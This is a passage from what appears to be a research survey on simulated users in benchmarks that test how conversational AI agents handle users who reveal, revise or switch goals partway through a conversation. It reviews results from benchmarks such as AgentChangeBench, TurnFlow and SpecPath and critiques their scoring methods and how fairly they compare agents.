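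The simulated user most similar to Kim and colleagues' is the one in *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its private notes contain facts to volunteer, facts to give when asked, and possible follow-up requests, some of which are supposed to occur to the user only on seeing a draft. It can ask for at most two revisions. Because the follow-ups are in the notes from the start, this counts as discovery, but there is no tree and no rule for which drafts prompt which request. The notes also list decisions that the user leaves to the agent, for which there is no hidden preference. The missing preferences aren't a problem because Song and colleagues use the conversations to describe how 18 models behave, such as whether they ask questions before or after their first answer, and don't score whether the result is right.

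## Goals that are revised or replaced partway

The simulated users described so far mostly reveal or discover preferences, and what they have already said stays true. When a user revises a detail or leaves one task for another, some of its earlier messages become obsolete. The agent must then work out which parts of the conversation still apply, and the designer must decide which version of the goal to score the agent against.

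Researchers studied goals that change partway through a conversation long before language models played the user. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a competition for programs that followed recorded conversations between callers and an automated restaurant guide. A caller could change a constraint partway, for instance by asking for a different type of food, and the program had to estimate the caller's current goal after every turn. Scoring was straightforward because each turn had a label and the conversations were already over. Recordings are less useful for testing an agent that talks to the user, because the agent's replies would have led to a different conversation.

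### How quickly an agent follows a shift

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in banking, retail and air travel. Each of its 315 tasks gives the simulated user an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. The user moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after the agent has taken a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The agent never sees the list, and its behaviour can affect when the user changes goals but not which goal comes next.

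Afterwards, a language model finds the shifts in the transcript and records when the agent first acknowledged the new goal, when it first called a relevant tool, and when it achieved the goal. If the user's goal shifts at turn 10 and these three events follow at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery time is (2, 3, 5). An event that never happens counts as infinitely late. The three numbers can be used to distinguish an agent that is slow to notice a shift from one that notices at once but is slow to act.

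The main result uses a simpler measure, the share of shifts from which an agent "recovered". On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. The tests date from 2025, so the difference is weak evidence about current models. The Gemini figure is also doubtful, because the researchers left it blank in the paper's appendix and explained that they lacked the credits to assess those runs.

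A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the user to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 79.2% of shifts on the same airline tasks, but its task score was 69.9%, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o. The task score combines correct actions, conduct and information given.

In practice, the recovery rate mostly measures how often the agent gives up and transfers the user. GPT-4o transferred the user in 7.8% of the airline shifts and recovered from all the others. Transfers also account for all but one percentage point of the shifts from which Claude didn't recover. An agent that notices a shift ten turns late still counts as having recovered, although Rana and colleagues interpret low recovery as a sign that agents persist in their old plan and detect shifts late.

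Transferring the user to a human can also be a reasonable response. In one published conversation, the simulated user is supposed to ask GPT-4o to unlock a bank card and later to dispute a charge. Instead it asks for both in its first message, so there is no shift to detect. When the dispute fails with an error, the user asks about wire-transfer limits, which aren't on its list of goals. GPT-4o has no tool for looking up the limits, so it transfers the user to a human.

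Many of the listed goals are also steps in a single task. For example, a customer who proves their identity in order to dispute a charge still has the same aim. The benchmark's shifts therefore range from the next step in a procedure to an unrelated request. Most of them are easy to notice because the user often announces them.

### Building a conversation backwards

In *AgentChangeBench*, each goal on the list needs its own record of the correct actions. Tack and colleagues avoid this work by building the conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer.

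Suppose the problem is that a cake stall at the school fair sells 40 cakes at $3 each, the ingredients cost $45, and the user wants to know the profit. The answer is $75. The construction has three steps:

1. A language model separates the problem into a function (calculate the profit) and its arguments (40 cakes, $3 each, $45 for ingredients). It then checks that nothing is missing and that the restated problem has the same answer.
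2. The model invents an earlier value for one of the arguments, such as 48 cakes. It may swap only one value, and the new value must contradict the original. If the model wrote "48 cakes with icing", a later correction to 40 would leave the icing in place.
3. The model invents an earlier task that the user might have asked about first, such as how many trays the stall needs. This task shares some arguments with the final one and may add its own, such as eight cakes to a tray. The added facts must not change the answer to the final problem. Repeating this step produces a longer chain of earlier tasks.

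A program then distributes reveals (disclosures of arguments), revisions and switches over the turns, following these rules:

- The first turn contains a task and at least one argument.
- No turn contains two tasks, or both the invented and the true value of the same argument.
- The user gives an invented value before correcting it.
- The user leaves a task only after revealing all of its arguments.
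- The conversation ends with the original problem, with every argument revealed at its true value.

With g switches and p revisions, the conversation needs at least 1 + g + p turns, and any further turns only reveal arguments. For the cake stall, one switch and one revision might produce this schedule:

| Turn | What the user adds | Change | Correct answer at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how many trays the stall needs for 48 cakes | Opening | Not yet known |
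| 2 | Each tray holds 8 cakes | Reveal | 6 trays |
| 3 | Asks for the profit instead; cakes cost $3 each | Switch and reveal | Not yet known |
| 4 | The ingredients cost $45 | Reveal | $99 |
| 5 | There are 40 cakes, not 48 | Revision | $75 |

The verifier checks only whether the last answer is $75. An agent that ignores the correction will still answer $99, and one that misses the switch may answer five trays.

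Each message gives only the new information, usually after a stock phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". The last message in the example therefore mentions neither the profit nor the price, and the agent has to collect them from earlier turns. For search tasks, a language model rewrites the messages to sound more natural, and a program checks that the rewritten messages keep the important values.

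### Results on four kinds of task

The main experiment uses each type of change twice, for up to seven turns. Tack and colleagues ran it on 200 arithmetic problems, 100 questions that require a database query, 100 research questions that require searching, and 50 software issues. The table shows each model's accuracy when it received the whole problem in one message, then its accuracy in the conversation with changes.

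| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
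| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Nearly every score fell, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. Gemini's score fell by only one task on software and three on database queries. The ranking also changes between columns. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most on database queries and search but was the only model whose score didn't fall on software.

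The arithmetic results are the most striking because the problems are so easy. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% when given each problem in a single message to 80.5%. But all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points and none scored above 83%, which is strangely uniform given how widely they differ on the other tasks. Some of the 200 conversations may be unclear to any reader, since GPT 5.1 alone checked the extracted problems, invented values and earlier tasks, and may have let through some that a person would have found confusing.

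In another test, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal after each turn of the arithmetic conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. GPT 5.1 may have lost track of clear conversations, or the switches themselves may be hard to interpret. Giving the same conversations to a few people would help show which explanation is right.

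### Separating reveals, revisions and switches

To find out which changes do the most harm, the researchers tested GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 with each type on its own. These are GPT 5.5's scores, with every listed type occurring twice:

| Changes | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
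| Switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions alone did little to lower GPT 5.5's scores, and its software score rose slightly. Switches were clearly the hardest change on arithmetic and database queries. On search, switches lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 3 points, while reveals lowered it by 19, although Tack and colleagues conclude that switches are consistently the hardest.

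Combining the types didn't always make a task harder either. On search, GPT 5.5 scored 11 points higher with all three types than with reveals alone. The agent can make up to 50 searches per turn, so a seven-turn conversation allows 350 searches and a three-turn one only 150. The extra searches may have compensated for some of the confusion.

Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the losses on arithmetic. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations with one change of each type. Its score was 87.5% when the researchers added three turns that only repeated earlier messages, but 82.0% when the three extra turns contained new changes. This control is useful, but it may understate the effect of length, since a repeated message gives the agent nothing new to remember and may serve as a reminder.

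A switch probably causes more trouble than a revision because only part of the earlier conversation remains relevant. In the cake example, the agent must remember the number of cakes but drop the question about trays. The arithmetic results support this explanation, since agents did better when they had to answer immediately after a switch than when reveals or revisions followed it. They seem to have struggled to combine old information with new changes.

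Agents may find it easier to follow an instruction that completely replaces an earlier one. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which users set rules for the agent's writing, such as avoiding pronouns. A language model judged every response. When the user replaced a rule, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, although it then often fell faster than at the start. When users added rules while keeping the old ones, accuracy fell by 63% over the conversation, compared with 26% for a single rule that never changed.

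### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

A simple revision also did limited harm in other experiments, at least on average. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a change that the user proposed and then accepted lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points, only 1.1 points more than two harmless clarifying questions did. When the user proposed the same change and then rejected it, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, although the task stayed the same.

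Agents sometimes kept using the old value after a revision. In one problem, the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 still subtracted 20% and reported that $720 remained instead of $696. Among conversations in which an agent succeeded without the interruption but failed with it, the wrong answer contained the old value in 31% of failures after an accepted change, and the rejected value in 60% of failures after a rejected one. These shares may overstate how often agents confused the values, because the check counts any mention of the value, even in an explanation.

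The wording may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. In the version that puts the whole exchange in one message, a user with a problem about four bags of onions announces a last-minute thought, "The chef bought 2 bags of onions", and then agrees to it. Few people would revise a fact this way, and it isn't obvious that the second number should replace the first. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points even in this version, so at least some of the loss from accepted changes doesn't depend on a long conversation.

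Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, found almost no average loss. For each of five changes to real software projects, they wrote several request histories that led to the same final requirements. One history stated the requirements directly, while the others repeated them, split them up, replaced an earlier rule or cancelled a temporary one. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% on average with the other four. Revisions may have done so little harm because the agents saw the whole history before starting work, so they had no code based on an outdated request.

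The same study reports that 35 of 100 successes with the direct request had at least one failure among the four other histories. Ordinary variation between runs could produce a similar number even if the history made no difference. If an agent had a 10% chance of failing on each run, the chance of at least one failure in four runs would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. More of these failures occurred in histories with simple repetition than in those that replaced a rule (19 compared with 8). The researchers acknowledge that the runs vary by chance and that revision can't be singled out as the cause. Running the direct request five times would show how many failures to expect when the history stays the same.

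### Restating the current goal

If agents fail because they lose track of the goal, a reminder should help. Tack and colleagues tried two kinds with GPT 5.5 on database queries. One was an instruction to list, before answering, the conditions that still applied. The other supplied the current task and all the values revealed so far, with any corrections already made. With two switches, the second reminder raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task was given in a single message.

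This suggests losing track of the goal caused about two-thirds of the loss. The rest occurred even though the last message contained everything the agent needed, as Laban and Hayashi also found with GPT-4o. A real system couldn't use this reminder directly, because the simulator writes it from the hidden goal state. An agent could write its own summary and ask the user to confirm it, but this experiment's scripted user can't answer.

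Training can also help agents keep track of changes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on changing arithmetic conversations for fewer than 50 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy in such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, while its accuracy on single-message tasks stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher was given the currently valid task in one message, while the copy in training was given the full conversation and learned to match the teacher's word probabilities. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%.

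The second method was less successful with rejected changes. It raised accuracy on them from 31.5% to 38.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers did about as well, at 39.1%. Rejected changes matter because the most recently mentioned value is the wrong one. In the conversations that Tack and colleagues build, the true value always comes after the invented one, so an agent could do well by always using the latest value. This shortcut would fail whenever a user considers a change and decides against it. Testing the trained Qwen model on rejected proposals would show whether it had learned the shortcut.

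### Why some software scores fell to zero

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved between 56% and 84% of the software tasks from a single message, and none in the changing conversations. Misunderstanding the user is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn. Typically, fewer than four of those calls ran or edited code, and the agents spent the rest exploring the project.

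The zeros therefore mainly measure whether an agent finishes within the budget. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers allowed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 200 calls per turn after noticing that they hit the limit more readily. DeepSeek's unchanged score of 76% may be partly due to this larger budget. The switches seem to have caused GPT 5.1's zeros. It scored 50% with reveals alone and 62% with revisions alone, but zero in every condition that included switches. Each switch gives the agent another software task to complete before the one that counts toward its score.

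Models can do better on a software task when they receive its requirements in stages. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 development tasks, with the requirements either all at once or in stages. On average, the models completed 40.3% of the tasks when given everything at once and 51.6% when given the requirements in stages, and every model did better with stages. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 59.0% to 68.9%.

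In these tasks, later requests only add to earlier ones, so all the agent's work on the first request contributes to the final product. Each new message also gives the agent another chance to work on the code. In the backward-built conversations, the agent first works on two invented tasks that don't count towards its score. The two experiments also use different models and budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of abandoned work. They still suggest that giving requests in stages can help when nothing has to be undone.

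### Exact scoring, but only at the end

Building backwards makes it easy to produce conversations with changing goals and an exact final score, but the verifier can't score anything before the last turn. In the cake example, an agent gets no credit for correctly answering "6 trays" on turn 2 and "$99" on turn 4, and it gets full marks for answering "$75" on turn 5 even if everything it wrote before that was nonsense.

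This hides mistakes that would matter to a real user. If the stall had ordered trays after turn 2, a wrong answer would already have cost money. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies a related problem, in which users interrupt agents during long web tasks after the agents have taken actions with lasting effects. If an agent has already booked the wrong flight, for example, correcting its final answer isn't enough.

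Intermediate scoring is possible, but it requires more work or a more restricted kind of change. Chen and colleagues were able to calculate a second correct answer for each revised task because they changed only one requirement. Feng and colleagues test every stage of a software project, and their tests remain valid because later requirements never cancel earlier ones. Of the features that worked at one stage, 11.4% failed when the researchers retested them later, a problem that the final score might not explain. Canaverde and colleagues can score every turn of an open-ended conversation, but they rely on a language-model judge, which was right about 94% of the time on answers written to obey or break a rule.

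The second limitation is that Tack and colleagues schedule every change before the agent writes anything. The user corrects 48 cakes to 40 whether the agent has answered, asked a question or pointed out that 48 seems too many. A language model may adapt the wording of the correction to the agent's last reply, but it can't change the content. The agent therefore can't prevent a revision by asking a better question earlier, or cause one by showing the user something unexpected. In *ACCORD*, by contrast, the user gives up an unachievable preference only after the agent reports the problem.

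A fixed schedule makes comparisons fairer because every agent faces the same changes in the same order. But it also prevents the simulated user from changing its mind in response to the agent's work. A parent might drop the hand-drawn style after seeing an ugly draft, or ask for a cheaper venue after learning the price. The backward method can reproduce the words of such a change, but the simulated user would say them even if the draft were good or the venue cheap.

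## Keeping the simulated user on its intended path and the agents comparable

A simulated user that reacts to the agent's work can change its goal for a believable reason, such as an ugly draft, but it can also drift from its goal by accident. The two look alike in a transcript. If the parent planning the school fair gives the date as the 20th and later writes the 13th, the designer may have intended the change, or the language model may have made an error. If it was an error, an agent that uses the 13th gets a low score even though it did what the user said.

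Reactions also make agents harder to compare, because the better score may go to the agent whose conversation happened to be easier.

### How often simulated users lose their goal

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations in which two small language models played customers and travellers. They sorted the users' failures to follow their goals into five kinds:

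- *Confusion* (33%): the user mixes up parts of the goal, for example by returning two items when it should exchange one of them.
- *Contradiction* (23%): the user breaks a stated fact, for example by inventing credit card details it isn't supposed to have.
- *Wrongful termination* (21%): the user leaves too early or never stops.
- *Poor length management* (12%): the user runs out of turns before it has raised everything.
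- *Misprioritisation* (11%): the user gets stuck on a part that can't be achieved, or leaves after finishing only one part.

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how many conversations went wrong. To measure that, the researchers built a goal tracker. One language model splits the goal into separate parts, and another updates the status of each part after every turn. Tasks and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "Attempted" counts as a success, so that a user isn't penalized when the agent's booking system fails. Preferences count as aligned once the user has expressed them. Facts about the user and rules for its behaviour start as aligned, and a single violation makes them permanently misaligned.

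With ordinary prompts, five models failed on between 9% and 39% of the parts on average, depending on the model and the set of goals. They were worst at following behavioural rules, such as "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself". No model followed more than 66% of these rules on any set, even with the researchers' improvements. Simulated users with moving goals may therefore do badly, because they often have to hold back a preference until the right question or draft comes. The 66% figure is rough, though, because human annotators agreed with the tracker on only 72.7% of the statuses for rules, compared with 85.7% of all statuses.

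The program can also steer the simulated user by showing it the tracker's current statuses before each reply. This raised the average success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 81.8% to 87.2% on airline tasks, but lowered the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 83.0% to 73.9% on the hardest set of goals.

Mehri and colleagues then trained two small models, first on conversations a larger model produced with the tracker's help, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward from the tracker. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 61.3% to 75.4% on the hardest set, but only from 82.0% to 83.2% on retail tasks, even though half of the training goals were for retail. On the hardest set, Llama got better at completing its tasks but worse at staying in character, and its score for facts about the user fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. Because the tracker supplied both the reward and the test score, the models may partly have learned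 what the tracker accepts.

The tracker also depends on the goal staying the same. It has no status for a preference that the user was right to drop, so if the user is meant to switch from the 13th to the 20th, the tracker's list of goal parts would have to change at the same point in the conversation.

Long goals are still difficult for more recent simulators. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user called UserLM-2.0 on real chatbot conversations, then rewarded it for conveying its whole goal, stopping at the right time and fooling a detector of simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a simulated user trained against a fixed detector soon learned to fool it with a narrow style.

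In the UserLM-2.0 evaluation, a conversation is valid if the user conveys at least 80% of its goal, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic faults such as repeating itself word for word, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. Its rate fell from 91% with one-part goals to 13% with seven-part goals.

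Validity is a poor measure of whether a simulated user stays on task, because a valid conversation must also sound human. GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid conversations only 6.7% of the time but conveyed 79.7% of its goals on average, compared with 88.0% for UserLM-2.0 and 96.0% for real users. The goals in this study never change, so it doesn't show whether UserLM-2.0 would carry out a planned change of goal at the right moment.

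### A user whose moves follow rules

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied rejected changes) leaves less of the user's behaviour to a language model. Each of its 490 scenarios contains an opening message, the facts and constraints to reveal, and an ordered list of aims. Each aim takes at most one turn and specifies which facts the user reveals on that turn.

In one scenario, the owner of a one-person gym, who knows only basic HTML, wants to build a simple booking page over a weekend. The owner later also wants a waiting list, online payments, automatically renewing subscriptions, and a dashboard that predicts which members will leave. By then, the agent should refuse to treat this as a weekend project and should suggest existing software or a developer.

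The simulated user, BRIDGE, takes three steps to write each reply:

1. A language model reads the agent's message and records what it did: which questions it asked, what information is missing, and which constraints it satisfied or broke.
2. Fixed rules use this record and the current aim to choose the user's move. The user might correct the agent, supply a fact, point out a contradiction, insist on a constraint or finish the topic.
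3. A language model puts the chosen move into words that suit the user's persona.

Suppose the agent asks how many members the gym has. The first step records the question, the rules select the move of supplying the fact, and the third step writes the sentence. Another agent that words the question differently should trigger the same move, if the first step parses both versions correctly.

Scoring also combines a language model with fixed rules. Every scenario lists what a correct final answer must and must not contain. For the gym, the model checks whether the answer deals with each risk and whether it endorses the expanded plan. It returns its findings as structured data, and ordinary code applies the scenario's rule to decide whether the agent passes. The rule may require every item, a minimum number of items, or the absence of a particular mistake.

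Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler simulated users on 40 scenarios. One was given the whole scenario and chose what to reveal. The other followed a preassigned list of moves, which a language model put into words. The researchers checked by hand whether each user asked the intended final question, revealed every essential fact, and avoided contradicting itself or giving away the answer. BRIDGE succeeded in 35 conversations, the user with preassigned moves in 14, and the freely prompted user in 3.

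A distorted simulated user can make an agent fail through no fault of its own. In one task, the user leaves work at 4:15 and has to join a call at 4:30, and the agent should notice the conflict when it plans the week. The simulated user with preassigned moves asked for the plan but never mentioned leaving at 4:15, so no agent could have passed.

BRIDGE still distorted five of the 40 conversations. In a separate check, human annotators rejected 13 of 100 scenarios because a constraint was implausible, the final challenge didn't follow from the facts, or the scoring criteria were unsound. If the two kinds of fault are independent, about 76% of conversations have both a sound scenario and a faithful simulated user.

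Keeping to the aims can also make the user stubborn. In another scenario, a candle maker who works alone considers an ever larger deal with a chain of shops. The agent, Kimi K2.5, objected repeatedly, but the user kept adding commitments because its aims required them. The agent complained that "you've consistently responded to every concern I raised by escalating your obligations". Some customers behave like this, but a more persuadable one would have reconsidered after the agent's good advice, and the test would have ended early.

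### Scope creep and goal shift

The nine agents passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of the scenarios. Kimi K3 came first with 292 passes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 288, a difference too small to mean much. (The paper abbreviates some model names, and the versions given here are the obvious readings.)

The five types of challenge gave very different results. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on the original scenarios, in which four agents received all the user's facts and the final request in one message.

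| Challenge | Range over nine agents | Mean | Failures that became passes in one message | Passes that stayed passes in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following updated constraints | 87–96% | 92% | 81% | 91% |
| Constraint collision | 49–79% | 57% | 78% | 92% |
| Preference override | 48–73% | 57% | 55% | 73% |
| Scope creep | 10–44% | 25% | 34% | 55% |
| Goal shift | 11–54% | 25% | 2% | 14% |

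Agents handle explicit revisions well. For example, when they learn that a dinner guest is not lactose intolerant after all, they usually stop avoiding dairy. Constraint collision tests whether agents can combine several limits, and preference override tests whether they let a hard requirement outweigh a habit.

In the goal-shift scenarios, the user asks whether a plan is sensible, then starts carrying it out before settling the question. For example, a new graduate asks whether a freelance business with eight clients is realistic. The agent raises doubts, and the graduate says they are visiting the first client that week and asks for last-minute advice. To pass, the agent has to return to the unresolved doubts. GPT-5.5 gave advice about the visit and failed.

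Here an agent succeeds by refusing to follow a goal switch, whereas Tack and colleagues reward agents for following one. Which response is right depends on whether the earlier question still matters. An agent trained only on switches that it should follow might do worse at goal shift.

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the conversation itself. When the agent received everything in one message, half of the 320 failures they retested became passes. This supports their explanation for updated constraints and constraint collision, where most failures became passes and most passes remained passes. The evidence is weaker for scope creep, which they cite as a clear example of an agent gradually committing itself to an impossible plan. Only about a third of those failures became passes, and nearly half of the passes became failures.

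For goal shift, using a single message turned one of 64 failures into a pass and preserved only three of 22 passes. Losing track of a long conversation can't be the main reason for these results. The single message contains the user's facts but none of the doubts the agent had raised itself, which may have helped it pass. The low scores may also reflect disagreement about the right answer, since some people would consider practical advice about a client visit reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria are policies they wrote themselves.

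Reminders made little difference overall. Asking agents to summarise the conversation as they went raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 7.3 points on a subset of scenarios, but no method raised the average of four agents by more than 0.6 points. In one goal-shift conversation, the agent treated the user's plan to sell something as settled in its summary and concentrated on how to sell it.

### Two agents in different conversations

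If simulated users react to what an agent says, different agents no longer receive the same sequence of messages. The test should measure some of this difference, because an agent that asks about the photocopier should be told about it. Conversations can therefore differ in a fair comparison, as long as the simulated user would respond to the same message in the same way, whichever agent sent it.

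Reusing a recorded conversation gives every agent identical messages, which seems fairer. To test this, Chen and colleagues selected pairs of agents in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed. They gave the second agent either the user's messages from the first agent's conversation or the whole conversation up to the final request. As a control, they gave agents their own earlier conversations.

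| What the agent received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other agent's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

An agent given a borrowed conversation therefore often ends up with the same result as the first agent. This makes sense when the whole conversation is borrowed, because an agent that reads "its own" earlier warning about a plan is likely to stand by it. The user's messages alone can have a similar effect, because the user was responding to the first agent's warnings and questions.

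However, the control makes the effect look clearer than it is. An agent that receives its own old conversation follows the same path again, so its verdict should rarely change. The researchers selected pairs with different verdicts, and some of those differences may have been due to chance. Giving each agent a fresh conversation with BRIDGE would show how often verdicts change without borrowing.

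Fixed scripts avoid the influence of another agent. On 200 matched tests, agents passed 43.5% of the time when templates supplied the scenario's facts on schedule and 36.5% of the time with BRIDGE. Templates never omit a fact or state it vaguely, which makes the task easier. Like Tack and colleagues' fixed schedules, though, they can't respond to the agent's work.

The problem with recordings is hard to see in the average scores, because some verdicts can change from pass to fail and others from fail to pass while the average stays nearly the same. Agents passed 35.0% of the tests when they received recorded user messages and 32.5% when they wrote only the final answer to a recorded conversation, both close to the result with BRIDGE.

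### Errors in reading the agent

Rules treat every agent the same only if the program correctly identifies what each agent has done. Saracay and colleagues found that the language model that reads the agent's messages in COSHOP correctly interpreted 74.0% of questions and 94.0% of example items. GPT-5.2 asks a median of nine questions per conversation, so at that rate the program would misread two or three of them.

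These errors may affect some agents more than others, for example those that pack several questions into a sentence instead of asking them in a numbered list. The benchmark would then record this as a difference in how well the agents help shoppers. Saracay and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

They also tried removing the reading step, so agents had to choose an action (ask, show or explain) and name the exact feature in the catalogue. Their performance fell sharply because they invented names, such as "color" for the feature the catalogue calls "perceived_colour_master_name". This version tests whether an agent knows the catalogue's labels, which wouldn't matter to a shopper.

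*ACCORD* instead checks the simulated user's reply. If the reply is inconsistent with the user's instructions or the conversation so far, the program generates a new one, up to five times. This can catch a user who reveals a preference too early, but the user still sometimes kept silent about a triggered preference. The check also removes the kind of contradictions real people make when they misremember what they said, unless the designer has written them into the instructions.

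### Swapping the parts and repeating the runs

Using the same simulated user for every agent, as *ACCORD* does with GPT-5.1, removes one obvious difference between their tests, but the ranking might still depend on which model plays the user. Chen and colleagues replaced BRIDGE's language model with two others on 100 scenarios, and no agent's pass rate changed by more than four points. The four agents stayed in the same order, although GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from four points to one.

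This is fairly reassuring, given how much scores depended on the simulated user in *UserProxyBench* and in Dai and colleagues' test without their update rule. BRIDGE is probably less sensitive because its model can't choose the user's moves. But all three versions shared the same rules and aims, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if another designer wrote them.

Changing the model that extracts evidence also had a modest effect. Three models led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of cases, and each agreed with human judges on 88% to 90% of a sample of 50. An error rate of about one in ten matters little for the 17-point gap between the best and worst agents, but it could easily change the ranking of the agents in the middle.

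The public release of *TurnFlow* brought a larger change, replacing some scenarios and updating the models used in the simulated user and the scoring. With all challenge types weighted equally, the five agents tested in both versions scored 6 to 13 points higher in the new one. GPT-5.5 moved from fourth of the five to second. The researchers warn against reading the higher scores as progress by the agents, and the new order suggests that the ranking also depends on the version. Rankings can shift even when the conversations stay the same. For example, a model's discovery score in Kim and colleagues' work depends on which other models are included.

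Repeating each conversation would show how much of the difference between agents is due to luck. Chen and colleagues repeated only the scoring, judging the same final answers 15 times and discarding any scenario for which a verdict changed. This makes the scores more consistent, but it can't show whether the judge is wrong every time, or whether an agent that failed would have passed in a second conversation.

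Running the simulations for the original comparison of 12 agents cost about $300, not counting the scoring and two agents that ran locally. At that rate, ten conversations per scenario would cost about $3,000. Repetition averages out random differences between conversations without making the user less realistic, but it doesn't correct systematic errors. If the program always misreads one agent's style of question, that agent's score will still be wrong after ten runs.

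### Labels taken from finished conversations

Designers may also want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated or changes their mind. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of doing this makes comparisons between agents unfair. Developers collect conversations between real users and an existing agent, use a language model to label each finished conversation (for example, "user ends up frustrated"), and then train a simulated user to write messages that fit the label.

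The old agent helped to cause the recorded outcome. Suppose a shop can recommend two products, one that customers buy 20% of the time and another that they buy 80% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. The simulated user therefore receives the label "buys" half of the time and acts on it. A new agent that always recommends the better product should make a sale 80% of the time, but in the simulation it still makes one only 50% of the time.

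A label such as "gives up the hand-drawn style" would have the same fault. If the old agent produced ugly drawings, the simulated parent may reject the style even when a new agent draws well. The parent would seem to be reacting to the draft, although the label had already determined the change of goal.

In principle, researchers could correct for this by giving each simulated conversation a weight, based on how likely a real user with that label would be to write those messages to the new agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the weights become less stable as the conversation gets longer. If each turn's correction has a variance of at least η, then after T turns the variance of the total weight is at least

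(1 + η)^T − 1

In the small example, η is 0.125 for the first turn. If it stayed at that value, the lower bound would be 0.80 after five turns and 2.25 after ten. A few conversations would then dominate the result, even if the simulated user's messages were natural.

They propose three remedies. The designer can fix only traits that exist before the conversation, such as impatience. The program can generate a new mood or intention on each turn, using only what has happened so far. Or the simulated user can receive a description of the agent during training, so that it learns how users respond to different agents.

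To test a combination of the first two, they gave the user a starting mood and a rule for how quickly its patience runs out. They then measured how often it became frustrated with four shopping agents, over 500 conversations each.

| Agent | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
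| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

The label made every agent look equally bad, while the impatient user revealed differences between them. This result follows partly from the design, because the rule makes the user lose patience with wordy agents such as the expert. The real users weren't selected for impatience, so nobody knows whether 38.6% is realistic.

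The designer also loses some control over whether the user changes. An impatient user may never become frustrated, and a parent who can be persuaded to drop the hand-drawn style may keep it. Testing how agents handle such a change would mean running many conversations in which it doesn't occur to get enough in which it does.

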